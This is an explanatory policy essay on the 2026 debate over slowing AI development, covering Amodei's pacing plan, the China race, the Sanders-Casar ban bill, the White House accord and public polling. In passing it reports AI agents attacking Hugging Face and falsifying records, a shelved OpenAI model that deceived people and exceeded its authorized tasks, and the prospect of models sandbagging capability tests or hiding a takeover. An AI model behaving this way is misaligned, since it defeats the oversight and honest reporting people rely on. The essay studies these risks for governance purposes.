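Supporters of speed also accuse Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). An opinion article in The Daily Wire makes a similar charge about Anthropic's support for limits on exports to China.

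Rules can favour big companies. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have nothing left. A law can avoid this by covering only the largest developers. An equal delay also favours whoever is in front, because they are still ahead after everyone has waited three months, and this advantage is harder to avoid. But a rule that helps Anthropic could also protect everyone else, so the charge that it favours Anthropic is a reason for someone else to write it.

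### The race with China

Most arguments for developing AI quickly rest on competition with China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) takes Trump's side on the race. Anthropic accepts much of the premise. Its essay on two scenarios for 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules. Anthropic thinks democracies can keep their lead because they have far more computing power.

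The idea of a race also helps people who sell AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025 to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". But the competition is real. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026.

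It is less clear what the winner of the AI race would get. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not by itself defeat a country with more factories and engineers. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories and engineers irrelevant.

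Whether the United States should race China depends on two dangers, losing control of AI and coming second. Suppose a slowdown lowered the chance of losing control from 20% to 10% but raised the chance that China got there first from 10% to 30%. Slowing down would be the better choice if losing control were more than twice as bad as coming second. These numbers are invented, but an argument for racing that considers only the chance of China winning leaves out the danger of losing control. China's developers could also lose control of their systems, which would be a disaster for Americans whoever was ahead.

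### Amodei's plan for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that developers must improve AI more slowly. He knows the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

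Amodei does not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023. The models of that time could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
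2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for the ability to pace development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

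Pacing is easier to endorse than to describe in detail. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing how fast AI develops according to how well institutions are coping, and complains that no one has worked out how to do this or enforce it. Road speed limits work because everyone agrees on what a kilometre is, but there is no agreed unit for AI progress. A government could limit the computing power used in training, but better methods would let companies do more with the same amount. It could limit scores on tests, but companies might then train models to score badly.

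### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei made a more definite proposal on November 30, in the second part of his essay. He wants federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. These positions count somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, since large companies usually prefer one national rule and limited liability.

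The speed limit would require a company to wait after finishing a new model before using it to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

Good's intelligence explosion shows what a waiting period could do. Take again the case in which the first step lasts a year and each later one half as long as the one before. If every generation also has to wait before anyone uses it to build another, the endless series no longer fits into two years, or into any fixed time:

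| Wait after each generation | Generations ready for use after three years |
|---|---|
| None | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The rule is a small burden while each generation takes months, but it matters more the faster AI improves itself. The difference between Anthropic's wait and the wait Amodei wants the law to require is large, because inspectors might be able to examine four new generations in three years but would struggle with 26, most of them arriving about two weeks apart.

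A waiting period between generations of models limits how many a company can build in a given time, but the company could make each generation a bigger advance. It could also call a new model an update to an old one and skip the wait. Someone would need to see what the company's researchers were running every day, which is why Amodei's plan depends on evaluators who work in the company's offices.

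Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but thinks Anthropic's practices are still far too weak and that its "Race to the Top" also pushes rivals to build faster.

### OpenAI holds back a model

Companies can sometimes slow down without a law. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of fears about cybersecurity. It then shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

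This is good evidence that a company will give up a release when its own tests go badly, even with competitors close behind. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November and cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's December results. Holding back a model may therefore have delayed OpenAI by weeks and left it with a better product.

But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results. A company in worse financial trouble, or one that thought a rival was about to overtake it, might have judged the same results differently. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally.

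A longer delay by one company would achieve less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is". That helps only if the new front-runner is more careful.

### How far a lead would stretch

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei wants the extra time for safety work without giving up America's lead. So unless China slows down too, American companies can delay by no more than the length of their lead.

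METR found that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If China's models improve at the same rate, a model that is *L* months ahead has a time horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long. Raschka estimates the lead at three months. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI put the lead over models that anyone can download at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

| American lead | Times more capable | Lead lasts if American companies stop | Lead lasts at half speed | Progress given up by then |
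|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |

The figures are only illustrative, since a model with twice the time horizon does not give a country twice the power. Raschka and Epoch AI also compared publicly available models, while the leading companies have better ones they have not released.

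Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on the table's estimates American companies are only three to seven months ahead of China. However they spread out the slowdown, they can give up only that much progress without falling behind. To gain more time, the United States would have to increase its lead, slow China down or persuade China to slow down as well.

Slowing American AI companies might also slow China. *America First* discusses a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what drives progress in open models, and suggests that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. If half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, a three-month lead would allow American companies to delay by six months. The article describes this as speculation. It also suggests that American companies could release models more slowly while continuing to improve them in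 private. That would protect the lead, but it would not give safety researchers more time before those companies had dangerous systems.

Amodei's other answer, in his September essay, is for Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. Export controls might well lengthen the lead, but they also give China less reason to trust the country that is asking it to slow down.

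### What governments have agreed

Amodei listed several possible agreements between the United States and its rivals, from easiest to hardest. They could ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Finally, they could limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

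The comparison with arms-control treaties is encouraging because enemies signed and kept them. But American satellites could photograph large, fixed missile silos, whereas a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from above as one serving customers. Each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or devices built into its chips, report on its most valuable computers, and would worry that they were also stealing secrets.

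So far the United States and China have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would be useful if rogue AI agents from one country attacked the other, because it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an act of war. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Almost any developer could claim to meet that standard, even one whose engineers approve AI decisions without reading them.

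Britain wants more countries involved. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could spread standards that the two would not negotiate between themselves. However, G20 members usually issue statements rather than binding rules, and the topics Burnham listed do not include a limit on speed.

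### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to go much further. On September 23, 2026, they unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such a system and get approval before releasing it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

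Some people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

Casar objects to letting companies decide how much risk to accept. He says that "is not how this works in any other industry". A company can't open a nuclear power station just because its own engineers feel comfortable with it. The comparison is fair for licensing, but no country permanently bans power stations above a certain level of performance.

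### Whether a court could recognize superintelligence

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

It is hard to say what would meet the first part. Deep Blue exceeded human ability at chess in 1997, so the law must mean ability across many fields, as Roll Call's summary puts it. Someone has to decide how many fields, and whether to compare the machine with an average person or with the best in each. With guidance from the mathematician Levent Alpöge, Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, while METR's staff saw no use in any of the AI evaluations that models had designed. A prosecutor could cite the proof to argue that such models exceed human ability, and the defence could cite the evaluations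 in reply. The law carries a prison penalty, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed an order in September for federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This makes the vocabulary more confusing, because official documents may now apply "super intelligence" even to a spam filter, although in the bill it means AI that could end humanity.

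Other laws have solved similar problems by choosing something measurable. In most American states, driving with 0.08% alcohol in the blood is an offence whether or not the driver felt drunk. The new department could ban systems that outperform professionals on, say, 95% of a fixed list of tasks, or that use more than a certain amount of computation. Any such line would be somewhat arbitrary, as 0.08% is, but people could obey it. Task scores would be easier to manipulate than a blood test, however, because a company could train its model to fail a few tasks, and a capable model might recognize the test and underperform on its own.

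Nobody can directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, since that would mean letting it try. Testers could instead check whether it has the necessary skills, such as breaking into computers, manipulating people and copying itself to other machines. If they wrongly judged it harmless, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

The bill partly addresses this by banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. These are much easier to test for, but the ban would be too broad. Models already deceive people, as the falsifications in the Hugging Face attack showed, so the ban on deception, read literally, could outlaw today's best models. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. A workable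 law would have to define how much deception, how often and in what circumstances, counts as a violation.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". This reasoning is sound if there may not be another warning. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, and people found out about it. A more capable swarm might do far more damage or hide what it was doing, so a government that waited for clearer evidence could get it too late.

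A ban also has a practical advantage over pacing because it leaves less room for argument. Both need a workable definition and a way to look inside data centres. Once those exist, an inspector enforcing a ban only has to find a forbidden project, while one enforcing a pace must judge whether a company has done enough safety work, and experts disagree about how much is enough.

Opponents of a ban object that it would give up enormous benefits, perhaps forever. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that would end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, but the Sanders-Casar ban is permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but a majority for repeal may never form, even if researchers solve alignment. The loss would be smaller if narrower tools could deliver most of what people want from AI.

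Leicht argues that it would be a blunder to pause AI progress and resume later from a worse position. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause and their total computing power doubled each year, they would resume with four times as much, and the first models afterwards could be a much larger jump than any before. The department could prevent this by limiting chips as well, but only in the United States.

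An American ban would not bind China, which could erase a three-month American lead in that time. The bill would require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home until such an agreement exists. Sanders can reply that other countries have little reason to negotiate a ban with a country racing to build superintelligence. Even groups that worry about superintelligence are divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

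### Whether companies should pace themselves

Amodei's plan gives AI companies a large say in how fast AI should develop. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but does not want the decision left to him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that each proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any proposal that gets in its way. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

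Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a government behind them that can impose ruinous fines, while an evaluator whom a company invites in can only write a report. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, since they would depend on the AI industry if it paid them as much as its own engineers, and would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much while sitting beside those engineers. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

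METR's record suggests that this view is too pessimistic about evaluators' honesty but right about their lack of power. METR sharply criticized Anthropic's risk report, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. Yet Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and METR could not have stopped a release. A law could fix both problems by having a public fund pay the evaluators and letting a regulator act on what they find. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has asked for something close to this, a national law that requires testing and lets the government block the most advanced models if they prove unsafe.

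### The White House accord

Instead of a law, the White House produced a two-page agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says that companies developing the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways.
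2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

The design is sensible because each layer can catch what the one before it missed. If each layer missed a tenth of serious problems, independently of the others, only 1 in 10,000 would get past all four. But the layers are not independent if the same company chooses the auditor, pays the team and appoints the board. If pressure to release a model affected all four layers at once, together they might miss a problem nearly as often as a single layer.

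The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Zuckerberg described it as "a start". One critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

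Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all six companies have since agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to hold a board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. "Who audits the AI auditors?" asks Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, an article about a loophole in the accord. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from strict requirements for auditors, but the question is a good one because AI auditors have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned. Accountants can check a company's books against rules that took a century to develop.

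### Why companies may need a law to slow down

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a slower pace. If four bakeries agree to bake less bread, the price rises and customers suffer, so the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the name Musk's AI company now uses), claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

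Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. An actual agreement to delay better models would be more serious, because customers would pay the same and get less, although they might also avoid a catastrophe. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

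Allowing companies to discuss safety with one another carries a risk, because they could also discuss prices. A law that sets the same waiting period for everyone would avoid this problem, since companies could obey it without making any agreement with one another. Antitrust law may make it hard for companies to coordinate the pace of development themselves, which is a reason for elected governments to set it.

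The chance of such a law has improved. The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Many Democrats may also prefer a milder measure than a ban.

### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

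People can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is unlikely, so Quinnipiac's result does not mean that 73% expect AI to kill everyone. The AP-NORC question is about speed, so its results fit support for pacing AI development at least as well as support for prohibiting it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll came closer to asking about a ban, but its 64% figure combined people who wanted developers to wait until superintelligence was proven safe with people who never wanted it at all.

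People answered all of these questions without being told the possible downsides of slowing down. Some who think AI is moving too fast might change their minds if slowing down meant a Chinese lead or a later cure for their own disease. Others might become more cautious if they learned how little the companies' own evaluators can rule out. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from both sides for several days before they vote, would better show what the public would accept after considering the downsides.

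Supporters of continuing at speed can say that voters do not understand the race with China, but given the polls, they still can't claim that voters asked for this policy. Americans can at least vote for a Congress that might regulate these companies, but people in other countries would share the danger without having a vote.
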